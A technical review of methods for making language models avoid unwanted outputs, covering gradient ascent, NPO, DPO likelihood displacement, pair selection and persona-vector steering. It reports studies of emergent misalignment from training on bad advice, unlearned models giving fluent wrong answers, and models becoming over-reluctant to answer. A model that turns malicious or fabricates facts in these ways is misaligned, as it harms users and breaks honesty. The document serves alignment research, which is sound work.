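Suppose a model is choosing a key length and gives "1024" a probability of 0.60, "2048" 0.30, "4096" 0.09 and "512" 0.01. The developer notices the occasional 512-bit key, which is extremely weak, and penalises it. The table shows what one step does, with a learning rate of 1 applied directly to the logits. (The numbers are invented, and real steps are far smaller.)

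| Update | "1024" | "2048" | "4096" | "512" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Gradient ascent on "512" | 0.683 | 0.253 | 0.062 | 0.002 |
| The same, five steps | 0.971 | 0.026 | 0.004 | under 0.001 |
| Unlikelihood on "512" | 0.601 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Gradient ascent on "1024" | 0.439 | 0.442 | 0.108 | 0.011 |
| Unlikelihood on "1024" | 0.361 | 0.515 | 0.113 | 0.011 |
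| Gradient ascent on "512" with cross-entropy on "2048" | 0.398 | 0.540 | 0.060 | 0.002 |

Gradient ascent on "512" cut its probability by about four fifths. But the probability of "1024", which is also insecure, rose by 0.083. Only a tenth of that increase came from "512", and the rest came from the two secure choices, which had not been penalised. After five steps, the model would write a 1024-bit key 97% of the time.

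Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It happens because gradient ascent raises the logits of all the other outputs, each by its own probability, so the most probable of them rises the most. Normalisation then subtracts the average rise, which for a small step is the sum of all the squared probabilities minus the probability of the penalised output. Only outputs whose probability is above this average gain. In the example, the average is 0.448 when "512" is penalised, so only "1024" gains. When "1024" is penalised, the average is negative and every other output gains.

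This threshold also explains the conditions under which Ren finds squeezing is worst. A model that is already confident has a larger sum of squares, and a rare target subtracts less from it, so both raise the threshold for every output except the most likely one. Ren shows that, at least in a simplified model where only the final layer learns, the penalised output always loses probability and the most likely of the other outputs always gains it. The remaining outputs can gain or lose, depending on the probabilities.

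Unlikelihood pushes in the same directions as gradient ascent, so it also causes squeezing. It barely harmed "2048" in the example only because it had almost no effect overall at p = 0.01.

The last row of the table adds an ordinary training example of the good output in the same context. The upward pushes on the bystanders now cancel, leaving "2048" pushed up and "512" pushed down, and even "1024" declines. This is a strong reason not to use a penalty by itself. But the cancellation is exact only while the good and bad texts share the same preceding words, because once they diverge, each penalty acts in its own context.

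Ren tested whether squeezing still occurs when bad examples are paired with good ones, using a toy model with a vocabulary of 16 tokens in which each prediction depended only on the previous token. The model was trained on random sequences, half as good examples and half as bad ones. Training on the good examples alone made the predictions flatter, but adding the bad ones made them more peaked, with probability collecting on a few dominant tokens in every context. Ren argues that a good example raises the probability only of outputs that resemble it, while penalties keep adding probability to the same dominant tokens. The effect can also reach other prompts, and is stronger for those more similar to the penalised example.

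*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion for models that read images as well as text. It traces squeezing to "easy negatives", bad answers to which the model already assigns low probability. On this account, the damage comes from failing to limit the penalty on these answers, not from penalising in itself. Bad examples that the model didn't write are often easy negatives, so a developer who collects insecure code from the internet and applies gradient ascent to all of it takes a considerable risk.

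### Reducing the weight on outputs that have already fallen

Much of what researchers know about runaway penalties comes from unlearning, the attempt to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a benchmark of 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 questions and answers. They then tried to make the model forget some of the authors.

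When gradient ascent was used to make the model forget 1% of the authors, the result was best after six steps and then deteriorated sharply. The model's general ability fell to zero, and its answers turned into gibberish or repeated words. Stopping early might have prevented this, but Zhang and colleagues found no consistent pattern in when to stop.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), the researchers' alternative to gradient ascent, compares the current probability p of a bad answer with its probability in the original model. If r is the ratio of the two, the loss is (2/β) log(1 + r^β), where β is a setting that the developer chooses. Its gradient is the gradient of log p multiplied by a weight, 2r^β/(1 + r^β). The weight is 1 at the start, when r is 1, and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. As β approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO approaches gradient ascent. For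 a simple classifier, the researchers prove that the parameters' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

The right β depends on the length of the penalised text, because p is the probability of the whole answer. With β = 0.1, a common default, the weight falls to about 0.002 when every token in a 100-token answer has lost half its probability, because r is then 2 to the power of −100. The penalty has practically stopped by that point. If the target is the single token "1024", the weight is still 0.97 after the token has lost half its probability. A developer who penalises one token at a time would need a much larger β to get the same protection.

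Unlikelihood's penalty weakens as the output becomes less probable, whereas NPO's weakens as the output's probability falls below its value at the start of training. For "512" in the example above, the first step of NPO is therefore identical to gradient ascent and causes the same squeezing. NPO prevents the runaway that follows under gradient ascent, but if the unwanted output was already rare before training, NPO doesn't protect other outputs from the first step.

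In the experiments, NPO worked best when combined with a retain loss, which is ordinary training on data the model was supposed to keep. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, only this combination forgot to a meaningful degree while keeping most of the model's general ability. "Meaningful" here means that a statistical test could not clearly distinguish the outputs from those of a model that had never seen the authors, which is weaker than showing that the two were the same. Increasing the weight on the retain loss also improved forgetting up to a weight of 2, but higher weights made it worse.

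When asked about an author it had been trained to forget, the model gave a fluent answer with the wrong facts. This counts as a success in unlearning, since a model never trained on text about the author might do the same, but in an assistant it would be a fabrication. The probability removed from the true answer had shifted to other plausible answers because the training data included no replacement answer.

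### Penalising only the model's own mistakes

Shifting probability to a model's other likely outputs is useful when most of those outputs are good. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, show how effective this can be. They had two Qwen models write eight answers to each of 7,500 maths problems and checked every answer automatically. They trained one version of each model only on its correct answers and another only with penalties for its incorrect ones.

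The penalised models improved without training on any correct answers. With its step-by-step "thinking" mode turned off, Qwen3-4B reached 94.0% on a standard maths test with one attempt per problem, and 98.0% when one correct answer in 64 attempts was enough. The same model with thinking turned on scores 94.5% and 97.8%. Training only on correct answers did not improve this model, and made it worse on two of the three tests when it had several attempts. The same training did help the other model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, when it had a single attempt. With more than eight attempts, that model did worse than before training because its answers had become too alike. The penalised version's answers stayed nearly as varied as they were before training.

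The same arithmetic explains both this effect and squeezing, although they look like opposites. Zhu and colleagues analyse a loss based on p instead of log p, which multiplies the push by p, making it p(1 − p). The push is 0.24 for an output with probability 0.60 and about 0.01 for one with probability 0.01. Training on the model's own samples has the same effect on average, even with log p, because the model is seldom penalised for outputs it seldom produces. The penalties therefore fall mainly on common mistakes, and the table above shows that penalising a common output raises the probability of all the others. Training on bad examples from elsewhere doesn't provide this protection.

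The method also relies on the model already being able to solve the problems. The researchers describe it as refining existing knowledge rather than teaching new behaviour. For key generation, it should work if the model sometimes writes "2048" unprompted. If nearly all the model's choices are insecure, penalties would mostly move it from one insecure choice to another. If it writes a weak key only once in a thousand answers, the developer has to generate and check about a thousand answers to apply one penalty.

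Giving penalties more weight than rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning also reportedly produced better overall results on three maths tests. So there seems to be no general reason to keep penalties small, as long as they apply to the model's own recent outputs.

### How the effect of a penalty changes during training

Most training combines penalties with rewards for good outputs, and an analysis of one update can't show how the two interact over thousands of steps. Wang, Wang and colleagues studied whole training runs in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025, revised 2026). They used a fully trained model's answers to new prompts as the endpoint of training. At earlier points in the run, they compared gradients to measure whether each part of the loss was moving the model toward those answers or away from them. This let them separate the penalties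 from the rewards within the same update.

With NPO, the penalty moved two small Llama models toward their final answers at every point measured. This is partly built into the method, since only the penalty was moving the models. In the larger model, the direction of the penalty matched the final answers less and less as training went on. This second result is more informative, and it fits earlier reports that training with penalties alone becomes unstable.

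The pattern changed in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses so that the preferred one gains probability relative to the rejected one. On prompts like those in training, the preferred responses accounted for most of the improvement and the rejected ones had no clear effect. On prompts from a different dataset, the preferred responses improved the model early in training while the rejected ones worked against that improvement, and later the reverse was true. Removing the penalty on rejected responses early in training, or the reward for preferred responses late in training, made the resulting model worse, so the opposing effect was not a fault.

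In reinforcement learning with two common algorithms, PPO and GRPO, rewards moved the model toward its final answers throughout training, and penalties moved it away. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalties keep the model exploring alternatives without steering it toward any particular one, though they say this interpretation may need revising. Using the model's own outputs doesn't alone explain the difference from DPO, since a version of DPO that used them behaved much like the ordinary one.

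They then used these findings to vary the weight of the penalty over time. For DPO, training starts with only the preferred responses, gradually shifts towards the rejected ones, and can end with only those. The table gives the percentage of the trained model's answers that another language model preferred to those of the model before DPO.

| Model | Ordinary DPO | Range over several alternative schedules |
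|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 72.1% | 83.6–87.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.1% | 69.5–77.5% |

Every schedule in these ranges beat ordinary DPO, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular setting. But the comparison didn't correct for length, and automated judges often favour longer answers, so part of the gain could have come from length. The researchers also used held-out prompts to choose the best point in each run, which could hide a later collapse.

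The results for reinforcement learning are harder to interpret. The adjusted versions scored higher in every setting, but the chosen adjustments had little in common. The best schedule reduced the penalty by up to 99% at intervals for one model and increased it by up to 80% for another. For a third, it never reduced the penalty by more than 0.1%, which is too small to be a convincing cause of any improvement. These experiments support changing the balance during DPO more strongly than they support any particular rule for reinforcement learning. They measured helpfulness, reasoning and tool use, and none tested whether a schedule suppresses a specific unwanted behaviour.

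### Choosing the settings and noticing failure

The developer first has to choose which outputs to penalise. Samples from the current model are safest, because they show the mistakes it actually makes. If the developer has only outside examples, it makes sense to measure the probability the model assigns to each and drop those it would almost never write. Within an example, the penalty should apply only to the tokens that make it bad, as in SafeCoder. Penalising all of `RSA.generate(bits=1024)` also makes the model less likely to call the function at all.

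The developer next chooses a loss. Unlikelihood suits a common behaviour, and NPO suits long answers that the model should stop giving. Plain gradient ascent is a poor choice for fixed examples, given how quickly it destroyed the Llama model. With any of these losses, the developer should also train on good answers to the same prompts, so that probability shifts from the unwanted answers to the good ones, and on ordinary data to preserve the model's other behaviour.

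Choosing the penalty's weight requires trying several values. Li and colleagues used unlikelihood to stop their chat model from overusing common words, and tried weights from 1 to 1,000. At a weight of 10, perplexity rose from 11.4 to 11.9. At 1,000, the model used common words at the human rate, but perplexity reached 14.4 and the replies overlapped less with those that people had written. The weight on ordinary data may have to increase with the amount being suppressed. Zhang and colleagues set it to 5 when the model had to forget half of the authors in the dataset, and to 12 when it had to forget nine tenths. Learning rates in these studies were low, typically between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, and the right number of steps varied too much to fix in advance.

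Repeated words and gibberish are obvious signs of failure, but they appear late. An earlier sign is a steady rise in KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original. It rose sharply under gradient ascent but slowly under NPO, where it levelled off, so a continuing rise is a reason to stop training. A sharp drop in the variety of answers suggests squeezing. Models can also become too reluctant to answer. In the experiments on fictitious authors, some methods that taught the model to say "I don't know" about the forgotten authors also led it to say this when asked common-sense questions.

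A falling rate of the bad output does not rule out these problems. The developer should also track the probabilities of "2048" and of insecure choices other than "1024" on the same prompts. If "1024" and "2048" are both falling, the probability is moving to other outputs, perhaps "512" or an answer with no key in it. Penalising "512" as well would help only if the most likely remaining choice were secure, so it is better to add more examples of "2048".

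## Training on preferred and rejected pairs

A penalty on "1024" is safer when training also includes a good answer to the same prompt. DPO combines the two in a single loss, which rewards a wider gap in likelihood between a preferred response and a rejected one. But the gap can widen even when the preferred response becomes less likely, which often happens. In one experiment, a model trained only to refuse harmful requests refused them less than half as often after training.

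### The loss and its gradient

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced a simpler method, known as DPO. Developers had previously trained a separate model to score responses, then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the language model's responses. DPO needs only the pairs and a frozen copy of the original model, called the reference model.

Let Δ⁺ be the change in the log-probability of the preferred response since the start of training, and Δ⁻ the same for the rejected response. The loss for one pair is

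−log σ(β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and β is a setting, often 0.1. A higher β makes the loss level off sooner, which keeps the model closer to the original. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction

βσ(β(Δ⁻ − Δ⁺)) × [∇log π(preferred) − ∇log π(rejected)],

where π is the probability the model gives to a whole response. The first term in the brackets raises the preferred response, exactly as SFT would. The second lowers the rejected response and, by itself, is gradient ascent. Both terms share the weight in front of the brackets, which starts at β/2 and shrinks as the gap grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this weight could make the model degenerate.

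The weight shrinks slowly. With β = 0.1, it falls to 1% of β only when the gap reaches about 46, which means the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's has grown by a factor of about 10²⁰. (In a 100-token response, that is a factor of only 1.6 per token.) The weight also depends only on the gap, so it doesn't prevent the preferred response's probability from falling along with the rejected one's.

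### How both responses can lose probability

Suppose the preferred response starts with a log-probability of −10 and the rejected one with −11. The table shows three ways to widen the gap by 7, with β = 0.1.

| Change | Preferred | Rejected | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | −11 | 0.693 |
| Preferred response rises | −3 | −11 | 0.403 |
| Preferred rises, rejected falls | −8 | −16 | 0.403 |
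| Both fall | −12 | −20 | 0.403 |

In the last row, the preferred response is 7.4 times less likely than before, yet the loss is as low as in the other two. Lowering the rejected response's probability can also reduce the loss further than raising the preferred response's can. The preferred response's log-probability can rise by at most 10 here, since no log-probability exceeds zero, whereas the rejected response's can fall without limit. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Rethinking DPO*. When they trained a small Qwen model repeatedly on a sample of preference data, both kinds of response became less likely.

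Several teams had noticed this effect before Razin, Malladi and colleagues named it likelihood displacement and analysed its causes in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They call it benign when the probability lost by the preferred response goes to responses about as good, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones.

In their simplest experiment, each run used one prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the answers were one token long. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on that prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

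| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | None listed |

In the last row, the probability went to other spellings of "yes", so the displacement was benign. Displacement was catastrophic when the preferred and rejected answers meant nearly the same thing.

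This differs from the earlier key-length example, where penalising "512" while training on "2048" made "2048" more likely. That example changed the logits directly, whereas a real model computes all its logits from one internal vector, the hidden embedding, by comparing it with a vector for each token. DPO shifts the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, which also raises the logit of any other token whose vector points that way.

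Suppose, with invented numbers, that token vectors differ only on a scale of negativity, with "Yes" at −2, "No" at 2 and "Never" at 3. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" shifts the hidden embedding by 2 − 3 = −1. Each logit changes by the token's position times that shift, so "No" falls by 2, "Never" falls by 3 and "Yes" rises by 2. "No" therefore gains 1 relative to "Never", which is the change the loss measures, but "Yes" gains 4 relative to "No".

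In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a general condition for one small training step. The preferred response loses probability when the inner product of the two responses' gradients is larger than the squared length of the preferred response's gradient. The example has the same structure, since 2 × 3 is larger than 2 × 2.

Jian and colleagues argue that the lost probability goes mainly to whatever was already most likely under the model, much as in the squeezing effect. They trained a small Qwen model on five correct and five incorrect answers to "11 × 12 = ?", leaving out the model's most likely response. The correct answers gained probability, but so did the omitted response. Razin and colleagues instead emphasize the direction of the shift, and both factors probably matter.

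### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to train two chat models to refuse more unsafe requests. For each unsafe request in SORRY-Bench, they sampled two responses from the model and, if only one was a refusal, marked the refusal as preferred. If both refused or both complied, another model picked the better response. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

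The models already refused most of the requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. Most of the training therefore taught the models to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never", and probability shifted from refusals to compliant responses. When the researchers trained separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two compliant responses, refusals fell in both cases.

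The responses came from the models themselves, which is usually safer for a penalty. But a model's responses to the same prompt also tend to be alike, which is a different problem for penalties.

To find harmful pairs before training, Razin and colleagues developed the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position of the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected response. The score is

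CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖².

This has the same form as Jian and colleagues' condition, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. It takes little computation, because the developer only has to run the model over the data once.

The researchers ranked the pairs in a large preference dataset by this score and trained models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. In all three models tested, the probability of the preferred responses fell more in sets with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring sets. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. Evidently, two responses can share many words without causing displacement, or share few and still be too similar for the model.

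Pairs with long rejected responses tend to score high because of length alone, since hidden embeddings nearly always have positive inner products with each other. Razin and colleagues therefore filtered pairs using a length-corrected version of the score.

Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rate, and by more than training on all the pairs with an added SFT term on the preferred response. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but the refusal rate dropped again when more were kept. The pairs with the highest scores tended to be those in which both responses were refusals or neither was, so a developer who can label each response as a refusal or not could probably get much of the benefit by removing those pairs.

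Filtering this strictly wastes most of the data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) suggests using difficult pairs for SFT instead of discarding them. On Llama-3-8B, this gave better results than DPO with an SFT term on every pair.

The SFT term can also dominate training. Cho and colleagues point out that with β = 0.1 and an SFT weight of 1, it pushes on the preferred response at least ten times as hard as DPO does. The imbalance grows as DPO's shared weight shrinks, and the model may end up imitating the dataset. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won 18.8% of comparisons against GPT-4 before training, 21.7% after DPO and only 4.1% after DPO with an SFT term. Mistral-7B-Instruct did slightly better with the same combination than with no training, so the damage isn't inevitable.

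### Changing the loss

Most remedies from 2025 and 2026 weaken the loss term for the rejected response. Readers can test each remedy by checking whether its loss still decreases in the last row of the first table, where both responses lost probability.

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies Δ⁻ by a factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.95, the loss in the example still falls, to 0.418, and even with 0.5 it falls to 0.576. The factor would have to be below 2/9 for this outcome to have a higher loss than no training. DPO-Shift therefore reduces how much displacement lowers the loss, but doesn't rule displacement out.

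It can still help a good deal. After training Llama 3-8B with a factor of 0.95, Yang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 4.5 on preferred responses from a test set, compared with 19.0 after ordinary DPO. However, the model separates preferred from rejected responses less well. On a ten-point test of conversation quality, ordinary DPO scored 6.51, a factor of 0.9 scored 6.74 and a factor of 0.5 scored 6.12. The factor should not exceed 1, because at 1.05 the model soon produced unreadable text.

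Cho and colleagues' Bounded-DPO limits how much the rejected response can contribute to the loss by replacing its current probability with a mixture of its current and original probabilities, usually half of each. However rare the response becomes, the mixture never falls below half the original probability. In the example, the loss now rises from 0.693 to 0.761, so minimizing the loss no longer favors that change. Cho and colleagues also prove that, for a single pair, the preferred response keeps at least half its original probability as long as the loss never rises. On an instruction-following test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.3 with Bounded-DPO and 72.7 with DPO, though each figure comes from a single run.

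The drawback is weaker direct suppression. Once the rejected response has lost most of its probability, lowering it more gains almost nothing, and any further decline has to come from making the preferred response more likely. That may not be enough for a behaviour that must be extremely rare.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) reduces the rejected term only for responses that are already unlikely. Its gate halves the term when the typical probability of a token in the rejected response falls to 0.10, and almost removes it as that probability nears zero. The paper compares this method with DPO-Shift, IPO (which targets a limited gap) and Cal-DPO (which targets a fixed reward for each response). The table shows changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M, a small model trained on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness.

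| Loss | Gap | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

DPO-Shift barely helped here, perhaps because Mouiche and Bahi trained a much smaller model than Yang and colleagues did, and made five or six passes over the data instead of one. Gate-DPO kept the probability of the preferred responses from falling but shrank the gap between preferred and rejected responses by about 40%. The problem also varies a lot between models. In LLaMA-7B, trained on the same kind of data, ordinary DPO hardly lowered the probability of the preferred responses. *ACPO* (2026), which also scales down the rejected term during training, kept that probability steadier in models that handle images.

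Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the assumptions behind the DPO loss. The derivation balances reward against KL divergence, which contains the term t log t for each response, where t is its new probability divided by its old one. This term is lowest when t is 1/e, or about 0.37. They prove that the same loss results if the divergence covers only the responses in the data. Under mild assumptions, the best solution to that narrower problem reduces each of those responses to at most 37% of its original probability.

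Their method, SquaredPO, replaces the term with ½(log t)², which is lowest at t = 1, where the probability hasn't changed. The function isn't convex (its curve doesn't always bend upward), but they show that the derivation still works. They used each method to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, then compared the summaries with the original model's. DPO's win rate was 51.8% after one pass through the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. SquaredPO's win rate stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%, so it avoided this decline but hardly improved on the original model.

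Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the preferred responses whose probability fell in the first pass, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. However, SquaredPO also pushes the rejected response down less. With β = 0.1, if only the rejected response's log-probability changes, from −11 to −14, DPO's loss falls to 0.554 and SquaredPO's falls to 0.002. SquaredPO training has then almost stopped, though the rejected response is only 20 times less likely than at the start.

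Im and colleagues keep the rejected term unchanged and add a penalty for any change in the combined probability of the two responses, adjusted for length. This discourages probability from shifting to responses outside the pair. With the new loss, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a 25.0% win rate against GPT-4, compared with 21.7% with DPO. They report a relative gain of more than 20%, but these figures give 15%. DPO lowered the model's average on general tests by 3.3 points, while the new loss raised it by 3.0. The developer has one more setting to choose, and the preferred response can gain little more probability than the rejected one loses, so it gains little if the rejected response was already unlikely.

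Im and colleagues also help explain why DPO often improves models despite displacement. In many of the Llama model's responses, one token's log-probability fell by about 10, while most tokens changed by less than 2.5. A few tokens can therefore make a whole response far less likely even if the model still writes very similar ones. A fall in the preferred response's probability is a reason to read some outputs, but it doesn't prove that training failed.

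The experiments with these losses mostly measured general quality and the probabilities of responses in the data, so they provide little evidence about how often a model will produce one forbidden behaviour. Razin and colleagues measured that when they compared filtering with an SFT term. For a developer who wants to make such a behaviour rarer, the evidence for choosing better pairs is more direct than the evidence for using these losses.

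### Building the pairs

Researchers disagree about how to choose pairs. In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), models trained poorly on pairs with only a small difference in score. The best results usually came from a preferred response two standard deviations above the average score and a rejected one two below. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the preferred response matters most and that the quality of the rejected one often matters less. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) notes that some researchers favour pairs with minimal differences.

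These recommendations are mostly about improving a model in general. To stop one behaviour, a developer needs rejected responses that contain it and preferred responses that are otherwise much the same. If the secure answers are also shorter and have fewer comments, DPO will also teach the model to write short, uncommented code. *Differential Information Distribution* formalises this idea. The change from the rejected responses to the original model's responses should match the change from the original model's responses to the target model's. If the target is the original model with safer keys, the ideal rejected responses come from a version of the original model that is more likely to write weak keys.

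The simplest way to build such pairs is to sample several responses to each prompt and sort them by whether they show the behaviour. *Q-Reflector* (2026) does this for a model that compares screenshots from before and after an action and gives a verdict. Its developers sampled five responses per case and paired correct verdicts with incorrect ones, requiring both responses to be complete and in the same format. They dropped cases without a usable response of each kind, which left 559 pairs from 880 cases. They warn that when a correct verdict comes with a wrong explanation, DPO will reinforce both.

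Sorting by overall quality is less reliable for this purpose. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), developers sampled four responses per prompt, had another model score them, and paired the highest with the lowest. When all four responses are refusals, this kind of ranking can produce the same kind of pair that caused the damage in Razin and colleagues' experiment. However, the report's rule of excluding any pair in which one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other is worth copying.

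If the model rarely writes weak keys, sampling will produce few pairs. The developer can then ask the model to rewrite a secure answer with a 1024-bit key and leave that request out of the training prompt. The Pink Elephant study revised in the opposite direction, removing a forbidden topic from a response to create the preferred version. But an edited answer may be one the model would almost never give, so the developer should check its probability first, as with any penalty.

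Careful editing produces two answers that are identical up to the number. The tokens before the number cancel out of the gradient because they appear in the same context in both answers, so the training signal starts at the number, where the behaviour begins. But the edited answers are also near-copies of each other, which gives them a CHES score close to zero. Distinct responses of similar length usually score below zero, so a strict filter on this score would discard the edited pairs first.

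The two aims conflict less than this suggests. Edit distance did not predict displacement, and the refusal pairs did harm because the two responses in each pair were alike in the respect that mattered. Two programs with different key lengths differ in that respect, even if they are otherwise identical. If such a pair scores high, it is worth testing in a short training run before it is discarded.

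Training on a pair may also raise the probability of responses beyond the preferred one, in the direction away from the rejected one. If the model represents key lengths on a scale, preferring "2048" over "1024" may also make "4096" more likely, which is harmless. Preferring "2048" over "4096" to save computing time could make the insecure "1024" more likely. This extrapolates from Razin and colleagues' one-word answers, so the trial run should cover all four key lengths, as with any penalty. If "2048" is falling and an insecure length is rising, the pairs need changing even though the loss looks good. If only the insecure lengths fall, the pairs are working, although the model may have learned to bypass the behaviour without losing it.

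## Changing activations during training

DPO changes how likely a model is to write particular responses, but the optimiser determines how the model changes internally. A developer can instead directly change the activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Preventative steering adds the internal pattern for an unwanted trait during training and stops adding it afterwards, while concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) removes the pattern during training. Both can greatly reduce emergent misalignment. But with preventative steering, the model may still learn the specific bad habit in the data, and either method can stop it from learning other things from the data.

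### Finding a direction for a trait

For each token, a model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, that passes through its layers in turn. Each layer computes an update from the list and adds it to the list, which *CircuitSteer* (2026) writes as h + F(h), where h is the list and F is the layer's computation. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 48 layers, the list holds 5,120 numbers. A direction is a vector of the same length, and its inner product with h measures how strongly the activations point that way.

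Researchers usually find a direction for a trait by contrasting two sets of answers. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used this method, and *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) followed its recipe to study an "evil" persona. Researchers prompt a model to answer questions maliciously, prompt it again to answer without malice, and have another model discard the answers that don't fit. They then average the activations over each set and subtract the harmless average from the malicious one. The resulting persona vector points from harmless answers toward malicious ones.

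The two sets of answers also differ in wording, which the vector may pick up. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, avoids this by having the model read the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. A narrow habit could still be hard to isolate. For example, two programs that differ only in key length might yield a direction for the number 1024 rather than for carelessness about security. Most studies of these methods have looked for broad traits such as malice, sycophancy and hallucination.

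A sparse autoencoder provides many candidate directions at once. Its encoder computes each feature's strength from h, and its decoder rebuilds h as a sum of directions, one per feature, weighted by those strengths. It has far more features than the residual stream has dimensions, but only a few are active at a time. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a "toxic persona" feature was particularly effective at controlling emergent misalignment.

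A developer still has to choose among tens of thousands of features. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice until it became broadly misaligned, and shortlisted the features whose activity had changed most. They added each one to the original model to see whether it caused misalignment, and subtracted it from the misaligned model to see whether it reduced misalignment. They then ranked the remaining features by how much each could change behaviour before too many answers became incoherent, and kept 20. A fair comparison required this ranking because some features degrade the model's answers much sooner than others. Features chosen only by change in activity, or at random, gave partial protection or none.

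### Steering a finished model

The simplest way to use a direction is to subtract a multiple of it from the residual stream whenever the model runs, usually at one layer and for every token. The weights don't change. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) did this for sycophancy and hallucination in three open chat models. Trait scores fell from between 4% and 34% to below 6%. Coherence stayed above 89%, except that it dropped to 40% when they steered Llama-3.1-8B against hallucination.

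A trait that fine-tuning has instilled is harder to remove. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice, and that steering it toward honesty reduced this to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) deleted a persona direction from a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on bad medical advice, which reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. Deleting it at every layer reduced the rate to 3.1% but made the model less coherent. In a similar test, Nadaf removed only about a third of the misalignment.

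The source of the direction also matters. Drake and Eberstadt took their direction from the misaligned model's own answers. A vector built with Chen and colleagues' method did not reduce misalignment in that model, although adding it to several other models caused misalignment. So a direction that can produce a behaviour isn't necessarily one that a particular model depends on. Steering also leaves the trait in the weights, so the trait returns when someone runs the model without steering.

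### Adding the direction during training

In preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced, the developer adds a multiple of the vector to the residual stream at each training step instead of subtracting it. The developer then computes the ordinary cross-entropy loss and updates the weights. The vector stays fixed during training, and the developer stops adding it afterward.

Grant and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using training answers that were openly malicious. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 91.7 out of 100 for evil. Adding the vector during training cut the score to 33.3 at a strength of 2 and to 2.8 at a strength of 9. On milder data, a strength of 2 cut the score from 34.3 to 1.3. After further training on malicious answers, a model that was already evil scored 61 points lower with steering than without.

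Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) used subtler data in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They trained the same model on bad answers in four domains, with and without an evil vector, and measured misalignment on general questions and on questions from the training domain.

| Training data | General, ordinary training | General, with steering | Same domain, ordinary training | Same domain, with steering |
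|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
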